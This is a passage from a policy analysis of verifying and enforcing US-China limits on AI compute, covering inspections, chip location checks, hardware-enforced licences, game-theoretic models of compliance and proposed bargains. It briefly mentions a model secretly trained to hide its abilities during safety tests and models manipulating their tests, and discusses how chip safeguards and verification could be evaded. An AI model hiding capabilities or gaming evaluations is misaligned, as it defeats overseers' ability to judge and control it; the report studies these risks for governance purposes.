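He also recalls the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on a technical calculation of how many were needed. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI agreement might similarly cover only what both sides could check easily.

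### Are data centres more like reactors or satellites?

Some technologies are easier to inspect safely than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapon technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

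| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: states relied on intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites after 1970: agreements almost always failed |

A technology can become easier or harder to limit by agreement over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets, and the two countries agreed to limit them without inspections. Satellites became harder to limit as more of them served both military and commercial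 purposes, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. American officials feared that inspections of spacecraft would reveal too much, and Soviet officials suspected that the Space Shuttle could be a weapon.

AI data centres seem to belong with the later satellites. The same chips can run a shopping service or plan military operations, and one building may serve many customers. Vaynman and Volpe's data do not test this because they leave out both components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only support weapons.

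Inspectors checking a compute limit would need to distinguish a large training run from other work, but would not have to decide whether the model was military or civilian. Governments could make inspections less risky by keeping the largest data centres away from sensitive military equipment, as Harack and colleagues recommend. This would be easier before armed forces came to depend on those data centres, which is a reason to agree on inspections early.

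### What a closed political system changes

Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary states to show why closed governments find inspections more dangerous. In the first, civilian companies own the relevant sites and a free press already reports much of what inspectors would see. The same inspection would reveal more in the second, where the military owns the sites and the government hides its weaknesses from its own people as well as from foreigners.

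China is somewhere between them. Private companies own many of its AI chips, but some of those chips may support censorship or surveillance. If inspectors could learn how those systems worked, the Communist Party might see the inspectors as a threat to its rule, even if they learned nothing about the country's armed forces.

A closedState also makes it harder to learn about violations from the people involved. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective because employees can reveal almost any kind of breach, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection among its four routes to verification. But China broadened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover more kinds of documents and data, so an engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors could face prison. A treaty could require immunity for witnesses, but few would rely on it if the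 government also controlled the courts.

Defectors can sometimes provide the missing information, but nobody can plan for them. Iraq's concealment of much of its biological weapons programme came to light after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled the country over a family dispute.

China has no independent regulator, so a Chinese agency's finding that a company had complied would not be separate evidence that the government had. Outsiders can still learn some things from official records, as they did when Chinese customs data showed the mismatch in server trade with Malaysia, but a government can stop publishing such records if they become embarrassing.

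Central control can also be an advantage when the violator is a company acting against the government's wishes. Beijing can order companies to register their chips, move them to a few sites or stop a training run, without waiting for a legislature or a lawsuit.

Local officials might still protect a company that brings jobs and prestige to their region. Local governments had a similar incentive to report clean air, because Beijing judged them partly on the results. Michael Greenstone and colleagues found in 2022 that reported levels of one pollutant rose by 35% when automatic monitors began sending readings directly to the central government. Automatic monitors in data centres could likewise stop local officials from hiding violations. They would be less useful against the central government if it controlled them, so a foreign or joint body would need to receive the readings directly.

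Political change could alter what a closed state will accept. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Adversaries that once had informal understandings may then agree to light monitoring, and those that expected deception may risk a deal with intensive inspections. If so, a change of leader in China might be an opportunity to negotiate, even though it would make China's behaviour harder to predict.

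### Secrecy in democracies

Democracies have often resisted inspections too. Between the world wars, British officials opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would reveal how poorly prepared Britain was. One minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to help defend it.

The United States rejected inspections for biological weapons but accepted them, with restrictions, under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under a 1998 law, the president can refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, samples may not leave the country for testing, and owners of private sites can insist on a warrant. If Congress attached similar conditions to an AI treaty, China would probably demand the same right to refuse, and each government could then keep inspectors out of the sites that mattered most.

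American AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to object to Chinese inspections. Their model weights and training methods are worth billions of dollars, and they might suspect the inspectors of working for competitors. The American government also lacks complete information about its own industry, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order that required companies to report large training runs.

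China would still find it easier to learn about American violations than the United States would to learn about Chinese ones, so the United States has more to learn from mutual inspections. Beijing could regard equal inspection rights as a bad bargain and ask for something in return, such as better access to chips.

### How better algorithms loosen a fixed limit

Even if both states comply, a fixed compute limit restricts AI less each year, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing power. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁶ operations will allow a model that would have needed 27 times as many operations at the start.

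It is uncertain how fast the compute needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition had halved every 16 months. Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that compute needs were falling about fourfold a year, which is equivalent to halving about every six months.

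| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | How far a fixed limit loosens in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, low end | 1.8-fold | 6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8-fold | 23-fold |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 64-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, high end | 5.3-fold | 147-fold |

These figures may not describe progress under a treaty. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to dangerous abilities. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of the gains appear mainly in large training runs and that small models have improved much more slowly. A limit that kept runs small might then stay effective for longer. But AI systems that help with research could speed up progress, and a limit on initial training would not stop developers from improving a model afterward or letting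 it compute for longer on each question.

Better algorithms also make violations harder to detect. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that once needed 29,000 chips for 100 days of training would need about 1,070 chips for the same period after three years. Inspectors would then have to account for about 99.985% of China's chip-hours to rule out such a run by arithmetic alone, up from 99.6%. They would also have to monitor many more small data centres.

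Governments could lower the limit on a schedule. If they assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, they would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep pace. But if compute needs fell only 1.8-fold a year, the limit would be about four and a half times too strict after three years. If they fell 5.3-fold a year, it would be more than five times too loose over the same period.

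Regular reviews would let the two governments correct the limit, but neither would know how efficient the other's secret methods had become. American companies publish fewer of their methods than leading Chinese developers do, so Beijing might have more reason to worry than Washington. Each review would also reopen the bargaining, because the state with better algorithms would lose less from a lower limit.

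## Can rules built into chips or software take the place of trust?

Inspectors can discover that a government has broken a limit on computing power, but they cannot prevent the breach. Functions built into chips might block the forbidden work, so that neither side would have to rely on the other's promise. Engineers have built the simplest of these functions, but none that could bind a great power. Both sides would still have to trust whoever designed the chips, made them and set the rules.

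### From location checks to expiring licences

The most mature function checks where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply, which the chip signs with its own secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the chip's firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100.

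A smuggler who delays the replies only makes a chip seem further away. To make it seem closer, he would need an unusually fast line or control of one of the servers. The check also doesn't work while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship. Inspectors can visit in person, but smugglers can fool them too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with a scheme that used dummy servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking chips at random and giving the owner a day or two to ship them to the nearest American embassy.

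The United States is moving towards compulsory location checks. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry association that includes Nvidia had said the requirements might be unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

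At the end of November, Nvidia made its tracking software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. The software covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

The Chip Security Act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to confirm it has a valid licence before connecting.

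Licences of this kind could also limit how much work a chip does. In a design by the researcher James Petrie, thousands of tiny security blocks each control a piece of the chip's essential circuitry. Each block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block stops that circuitry unless a newly signed licence has arrived. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5% of an H100. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) doubts that blocks this small would leave enough room for defences against attackers who measure a chip's power use to extract its secrets. Metering could be cheaper if it used counters the H100 already has, but engineers designed those for debugging, so a determined owner could probably falsify their readings.

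Whoever issues the licences could shut down a buyer's AI industry by not renewing them. That might change little for a Gulf monarchy that already depends on continued American shipments. China would see it as the kill switch that its regulator suspected in the H20. Eastland also reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s in China, so few new chips there may carry American built-in controls.

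### How ready is the technology?

Ansari surveyed 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and rated how close each is to being ready for use. Some appear at more than one readiness level because a simple version is easier to build than a secure one. The table gives examples.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Physical inspections, power monitoring, reports of large training runs |
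| Near-term | Engineers could build it without fundamental research | Location checks in software, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Metering on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches, licences that the hardware enforces |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it yet | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval, limits inside chips on communication between them |

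Ansari alone assigned the ratings, based on his reading of published work rather than on tests. Where sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating. He concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least ready.

He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. A programme that began in early 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and 2035. The plan also depends on a few companies continuing to make nearly all advanced chips, and China is spending heavily to end its dependence on them.

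### A processor that both sides could trust

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could keep records and sign statements about them.

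The guarantee processors in a data centre could add up their records and certify that a model stayed below an agreed limit, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example, without revealing the exact total or anything about how the model worked. If sensors detected somebody trying to open an enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign anything. It could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disabled the AI chip.

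States could use these devices only to verify what chips had done, or they could add rules that prevented a chip from doing certain work. A rule about the size of a training run is much easier to write than one about its purpose, because a chip cannot detect whether someone will use a chemistry calculation to make a medicine or a poison. A rule could require a model to pass a safety test before training continued, but a developer might secretly train the model to hide its abilities during the test. Petrie and his colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

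### Would two rivals stay in the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simple model to ask whether two rival states would keep to an agreement based on these devices. Each state receives a value of 1 while both comply. If one cheats, the other soon finds out and a race begins. The race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability p. Otherwise one state wins and receives W, while the loser receives nothing. If f is the chance that the first state to cheat wins a race that avoids catastrophe, complying is better when

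**W(1 − p)f < 1**

Unlike the compliance condition derived earlier, this one has no term for detection lag, but slow detection raises f. If W is 1.5 and p is 10%, the agreement holds as long as f is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think fast verification could keep f below that level.

Their result depends heavily on how much a government values winning. The table shows the highest f at which the agreement holds.

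| Value of winning (W) | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

If the two states are otherwise equal, cheating first should give at least an even chance of winning. The agreement therefore fails everywhere in the bottom row, however fast cheating is detected. Aarne and Petrie chose a W of 1.5 as a compromise. A government content with its present position would put W near 1, while one that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10.

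They also write that the agreement is stable regardless of f if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/W. This is a mistake, since their own inequality gives 1 − 1/W. The two formulas agree when W is 2, but if W is 4, the risk would have to exceed 75% rather than 25%.

Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They argue that this risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race. But a government that thought a race was safe would have less reason to comply.

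The model also treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth half as much as the agreement, the limit on f in their main example would fall from 74% to 61%. An autocrat who expected to be removed from office or killed if he lost the race might see little difference between losing and a catastrophe, and would then have more reason to comply. But he might also value winning more than an elected leader would, if powerful AI could keep him in office. The model therefore doesn't show which kind of government would be the safer partner.

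A state that is already ahead has less reason to join. If it had an 80% chance of winning without an agreement and W were 1.5, it would join only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17%. Its rival could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to it.

### Is it better to verify or to prevent?

If an agreement only requires verification, every chip can still do forbidden work. A government could stop providing proof and begin a banned training run the same day. Its rival could do the same, so the agreement might suddenly give way to a race in which both used large amounts of computing power and ignored earlier safety measures.

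Rules enforced by the chips would make leaving a bargain slower. In the basic version that Aarne and Petrie describe, a chip accepts new rules only if every member of a small group of major states or blocs has signed them cryptographically. A government that wanted to leave could not rewrite the rules on its own chips. It would have to break the chips' protections or build new chips without those protections, which would give the other members time to respond.

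Each set of rules would also expire after perhaps three months, and chips without an update would lock, so that nobody could keep using an old version. Any one state could then paralyse AI everywhere by refusing to sign an update, so Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the old rules. With three signatories, however, two could refuse an extension unless the third made concessions.

If one state could extend the rules by itself, it could sign a stricter set in public and secretly extend the looser one for a hidden data centre. If asked about the chips there, it could claim that they had gone missing in transit.

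Aarne and Petrie lean toward the view that an agreement is more stable if it is easier to leave. When an agreement only verifies compliance, the victim of cheating can respond at once because its own chips are unrestricted. When the rules are enforced, a state that has secretly learned to break the protections can race ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted. If the cheating state is also a signatory, it can refuse to approve the change that would lift those restrictions.

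Suppose the side that cheats first has a 60% chance of winning under a verification agreement and an 85% chance under enforced rules. If W is 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, cheating is worth 0.81 under the verification agreement and 1.15 under enforced rules, so only the verification agreement holds.

Aarne and Petrie think enforced rules might be more stable than verification if a few hours of unrestricted computing could give a state a decisive advantage, because even an immediate response would come too late. They do not think such a rapid advantage is currently plausible. Their preference for verification also depends on a state being able to break many chips quickly. If technicians had to open every enclosure by hand, enforced rules would slow a cheating state much as intended.

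### Who holds, makes and audits the chips?

A government that physically holds the chips can study them in its best laboratories for years. Ansari expects companies to mostly attack the software, while states could cut chips open and rewire them with ion beams. But he considers doing this to thousands of chips economically implausible, even for a state. He therefore argues that protections don't need to be perfect if tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find, as it does with the seals on nuclear material.

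Chip-based enforcement works for rules on large training runs, which need thousands of chips. It works less well for preventing the theft of a powerful model, since one compromised device might be enough to steal it. A firmware flaw could also unlock a large number of chips at once. Inspectors would still need access to the buildings to check the chips for marks of tampering.

Hidden flaws could enter the design long before any chip reached a data centre. Experts have suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, so Chinese officials would have reason to examine an American design closely. Aarne and Petrie discuss several remedies:

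- Engineers from both sides could develop an open design together and justify each choice.
- Each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed.
- Each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open.

The last idea would not work for the guarantee processor itself, because the processor's maker might hide a flaw in it that would let the maker switch off the other side's chips. The second ARIA report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggests certifying these processors much as governments already certify hardware that protects encryption keys.

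Both sides would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing staff from each bloc there, sending chips to randomly chosen test centres and examining a small sample in great detail. With a sample of one chip in 1,000, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one altered chip if a saboteur had altered 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance if he had altered one. They would still have to recognise the flaw.

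None of this would control the millions of chips already in use, or any that China made for itself without a guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie think a census could find most existing chips, because a few companies own them, and that engineers could refit some. They accept that it would be hard to prove that no government had a secret data centre.

Finding hidden chips may become the weakest part of any agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which four include kill switches and three include licences that chips can check offline. It finds that the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. If a dangerous model comes to require fewer chips, locks remain useful because they work on each chip separately, but hidden chips become harder to find.

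Aarne and Petrie reply that states with more computing power would stay ahead of anyone with a small hidden stock of chips, and could use their better AI for defence. That is reassuring if the hidden stock belongs to terrorists or a small company, but less so if it belongs to China or the United States while the other country's chips are locked.

### Can software make a binding promise?

Some limits that states want concern what an AI system does rather than how large it is. A developer could write into a model's specification that the model must never help attack another country, which Patell and Guest see as a signal of good intent. But a specification is a document that developers train the model to follow, not code that the model executes, and the training does not always work.

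Anyone who has the model's weights can also retrain it. Ansari cites research that this typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, so a government could remove a limit cheaply and in private.

Guarantee processors could help show a rival which version of a model was running. A developer could encrypt a model so that only approved devices could run it, and only with its safeguards in place. Aarne and Petrie also imagine that owners of drones could prove the drones had been trained to refuse offensive missions. They call this one of their most speculative ideas and acknowledge that people may disagree about whether a strike on enemy territory can count as defence.

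#### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a stronger form of commitment in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his model, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Players cannot change their programs afterwards.

Take the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which each state receives 3 if both comply, 1 if both race, and 5 if it alone cheats. Let a state that complies while the other cheats receive 0. Suppose that each state submits this program:

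*If the other program is identical to this one, comply. Otherwise, race.*

Both programs find a match, so both states comply and receive 3. If one state submits a program that always races, the other program finds a difference and races too, and each state receives 1. Neither state can gain by changing its program. This works even if the states meet only once and don't care about the future, because the punishment comes at the same time as the cheating.

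The program in this example is fragile, since one extra space in the other program's text would make the first program race. Later researchers found less fragile versions. In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld proposed one that occasionally cooperates without checking, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response.

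If Oesterheld's program complies 5% of the time without checking the other program, two copies of it will always comply. Each simulates the other in a chain that ends, after about 20 steps on average, with a copy that complies without checking. A program that always races against it would get a payoff of 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest. That averages 1.2, less than the 3 it would get by complying.

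Governments cannot yet meet the assumptions behind these results. Unlike a program, a state has leaders who can overrule any software they install. Each side would also have to know that the code it read was the code in use, and that no other system could do the forbidden work. Researchers can read every number in a modern AI model and still be unable to predict what it will do. Showing a rival those numbers would also let the rival copy the model.

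A program simpler than an AI model might come closer to replacing trust. Each state could run a short program that renewed the other's chip licences for a month only after receiving valid proof that the other state had kept to the agreed limit. Both governments could read the two programs, and guarantee processors could certify that nobody had altered them. But hidden chips would need no licence, and a false alarm could shut down AI in both countries. Leaders would probably demand a way to override the system, which would weaken the commitment.

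### Who would control the rules?

A system strong enough to bind the United States and China could also control everyone else. Countries without a chip industry would be subject to rules that others had agreed to. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown political rather than technical, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much power over them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a signature, but they expect major states to insist on their own veto.

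The system could also increase a government's power over its own people. If every chip needed an operating licence from the local government, officials could refuse to renew the licence of a company that had criticised them. Aarne and Petrie want participating states to write protections against abuse into their laws or even their constitutions. These protections would have little effect in China, which has no independent courts to enforce them.

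They also propose building limits into the technology. The rules would apply only to specialised AI chips, not to phones or home computers. Small clusters could always run whatever their owners liked, though Aarne and Petrie expect this guarantee to be very hard to build into early versions. A licence from any one of several major states could also be enough to keep a chip running, so disabling it would require all of them to agree. That would protect a company in a small country from American or Chinese pressure, but it would also let China or the United States license its own chips after breaking the agreement.

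An agreement limited to verification gives governments less new power, because they cannot use it to block work and a chip's owner can refuse to provide proof. A company in a democracy could challenge an improper demand in court, but a Chinese company that refused its own government would take a much greater risk. Chinese officials could also use the same proofs to check that the company's models followed censorship rules. The United States would have to consider whether a device that let it verify Chinese promises might also help the Chinese Communist Party control what citizens do with AI.

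Spreading power among more signatories would make abuse harder but would also make the rules harder to tighten. If every signatory must approve a change, the government least worried about a danger decides how strict the rules can be. If a majority is enough, a great power could lose a vote about its own computers. For example, if a change needed seven votes out of ten, a state with three votes could not stop the others from slowing down a type of chip that only that state used.

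## Which larger bargains have been proposed, and would they hold?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about frontier AI but have not agreed to limit it. Researchers, company leaders and the Chinese government have proposed larger bargains, ranging from a halt that might last decades to a new international organisation. To last, a bargain would need terms that China accepts while it is behind and that the United States still keeps if it pulls further ahead.

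### A halt led by the United States and China

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the two countries lead a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The halt would last until the danger had passed. One sign of that would be several years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

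| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with under 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Banned |
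| Running existing models | Allowed |

The upper limit is one-hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much training compute as the draft would allow. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the upper limit and 18 days to reach the lower one.

The research ban is the most unusual part of the draft. Scher and colleagues think it is necessary because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on chips ineffective. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then in five years 16 chips could do work that takes about 3,900 today. A single discovery could also bring a sudden jump, as happened with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which equalled about two years of ordinary progress. To check compliance, inspectors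 would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. This is feasible only because few people have the relevant skills, perhaps tens of thousands at most.

China and the United States would each give up more capable models and admit inspectors in return for assurance that the other was not secretly building a superintelligence. Countries outside the agreement would first face export controls and sanctions, and the penalties could escalate to disrupting their AI projects. These measures would work much better against a small country than against China or the United States. If either of those two broke the agreement, the other's most effective response might be to start racing again.

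Scher and colleagues acknowledge that both countries would also keep their chips, so either could leave and quickly begin a large training run. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could mean that starting such a run would take a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would stop a rogue state, though that leaves open what would stop a great power.

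*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a plan in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. It argues that such an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a cheater would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage, which would give the other country time to respond. The known restart date would also weaken enforcement as 2040 approached.

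The 2025 draft may also be going out of date, because it lets people keep running existing models on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and predicts that China will have an equally good one within months of Mythos's release.

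Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with limits inside the United States and moving to international ones as early as possible. But *Agreements Have a Clock* warns that domestic limits can also increase global risk, because a government that holds back alone is exposed to progress abroad.

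### Limits that begin at a warning sign

Governments might find it easier to agree on when to slow down than to agree to stop now. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that they choose a set of warning signs in advance. These might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If the signs showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause.

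Each side would make only a conditional promise and would gain some protection against a catastrophe that neither wants. Wagman argues that the two governments need not agree on censorship, surveillance or military AI to make this bargain. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, similarly suggests that the two countries set up an emergency line and define what kind of "genuine security threat" should lead them to slow down.

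An agreement to pause at a warning sign could be hard to sustain if countries reach the sign at different times. Suppose each must pause for six months when its own models reach it, and China is six and a half months behind. American developers would stop first. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, they would be only about two weeks behind when their own pause began. The gap would then widen again, so they would be most tempted to carry on just when the agreement first required them to stop. A rule that stopped both countries on the same day would avoid this, but it would preserve the American lead throughout the pause.

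But Chinese developers might slow down, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American developers' computing power would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

Governments would also have to trust reports about what happens inside companies. Independent evaluators working there could help, but Wagman notes that they would not show Beijing what an American laboratory was hiding, or show Washington what a Chinese one was hiding. Chinese companies publish little that outsiders could use. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites research by Concordia AI which found that only five of China's ten leading developers reported any safety test results alongside a release over the past year.

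Wagman responds that verification doesn't have to be perfect if cheating can be detected and its consequences are bad enough to make compliance worthwhile. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. A similar list for AI could hurt a small financial centre or a chip importer, but would be a much weaker threat to the United States or China.

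### Using the threat of throttling

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect China to reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. The most obvious target is China's supply of advanced chips and rented computing power. Under the deal, the United States would not restrict that supply, and both countries would slow their own companies.

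In the earlier numerical example, such a threat could help an unequal deal survive. A state that received 2 from the deal, instead of an equal share of 3, would cheat if the detection lag exceeded two periods. If throttling lowered the value of an open race from 1 to 0 for that state, it would comply for any lag up to four periods. But if it expected to lose 1 whether it complied or not, the limit would return to two periods. The threat therefore works only if China believes that the United States will carry it out if China cheats, and not otherwise.

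There are reasons to doubt both. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent months pressing for the November 2026 rule on rented chips, but Trump's efforts to win over Xi and advisers wary of a trade war slowed it, according to Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Analysts in Beijing and Shanghai worry that if American politicians slow their own companies, they will impose a matching slowdown on China to avoid being accused of handing it victory. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that these analysts admit in private how badly their companies need American chips. Throttling the chip supply would therefore hurt China, but China may expect it however it behaves.

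In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group says Washington could negotiate with China over technology controls or enforce them strictly, but considers a middle path more likely. Goldstein and Salib's plan would need some of each, because officials would have to enforce the controls well enough to frighten Beijing, then relax them or hold them steady when it complied. China could respond with its own controls on rare earths, as it did in 2025.

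The Korea Times' article argues instead that governments should keep AI safety apart from their economic contest, since a threat to human survival should not become a bargaining chip. Keeping them apart would protect the safety talks from trade disputes, but it would remove the main thing the United States could offer China for slowing down.

### Technology in return for restraint

A state that is ahead in AI could offer its rival something useful instead of threatening it. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a race in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. They take the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons can receive help with civilian nuclear power. They note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine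 have.

They explain why money would not work as well. If the leader paid in one sum, the follower could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would have no reason to continue once the follower could no longer catch up. The follower would foresee this and refuse the deal.

Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead. If it pays its rival to stop and continues its own research, it will be 36 months ahead after two years. If it hands over everything more than a year old, the gap will still be 12 months. Each side can punish the other, the follower by racing again and the leader by ending the sharing. Sharing also saves them from paying twice for the same research, and the follower does not have to repeat the leader's mistakes.

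Whether a deal is possible depends on the size of the gap between the leader and the follower. When small advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a distant follower to stay out of the race. When those advances are valuable and being first matters a great deal, the follower must be close enough to force the leader to bargain. In some cases, a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager also find that a deal can survive imperfect monitoring by either side.

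Shared technology could help the follower cheat. This problem is worse for AI than for nuclear power, because a better general-purpose model can help with almost any project, including building its own successor. Some scholars suspect that civilian nuclear assistance has spread knowledge useful for weapons. Stafford and Trager would limit sharing to discoveries the leader had already tested. The nuclear comparison is loose, because the superpowers shared civilian technology mostly with far weaker countries and did not keep each other out of a nuclear arms race this way.

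### A coalition of democracies first

Some proposals postpone the bargain until democracies have a commanding lead. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described an "entente" of democracies that would secure its own chip supply, slow its adversaries' access to chips and build powerful AI first. It would offer a growing number of countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Eventually, its adversaries would also be better off accepting that offer than continuing to compete.

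Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, also from 2024, depends less on military power. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them. In both plans, the coalition would withhold chips and technology from countries that broke the rules.

An adversary would have to trust the coalition to keep its offer open after the coalition had won. By then the coalition would need little from anyone, which is the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. Supporters can reply that a coalition of many countries would restrain its strongest member, and that a world dominated by an authoritarian state would be worse. These arguments give democracies a reason to join but don't reassure China. Amodei has since moved some way towards a deal with rivals. According to Wagman, his September 2026 call to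 pace frontier development includes eventual cooperation with China.

### Does racing for dominance invite an attack?

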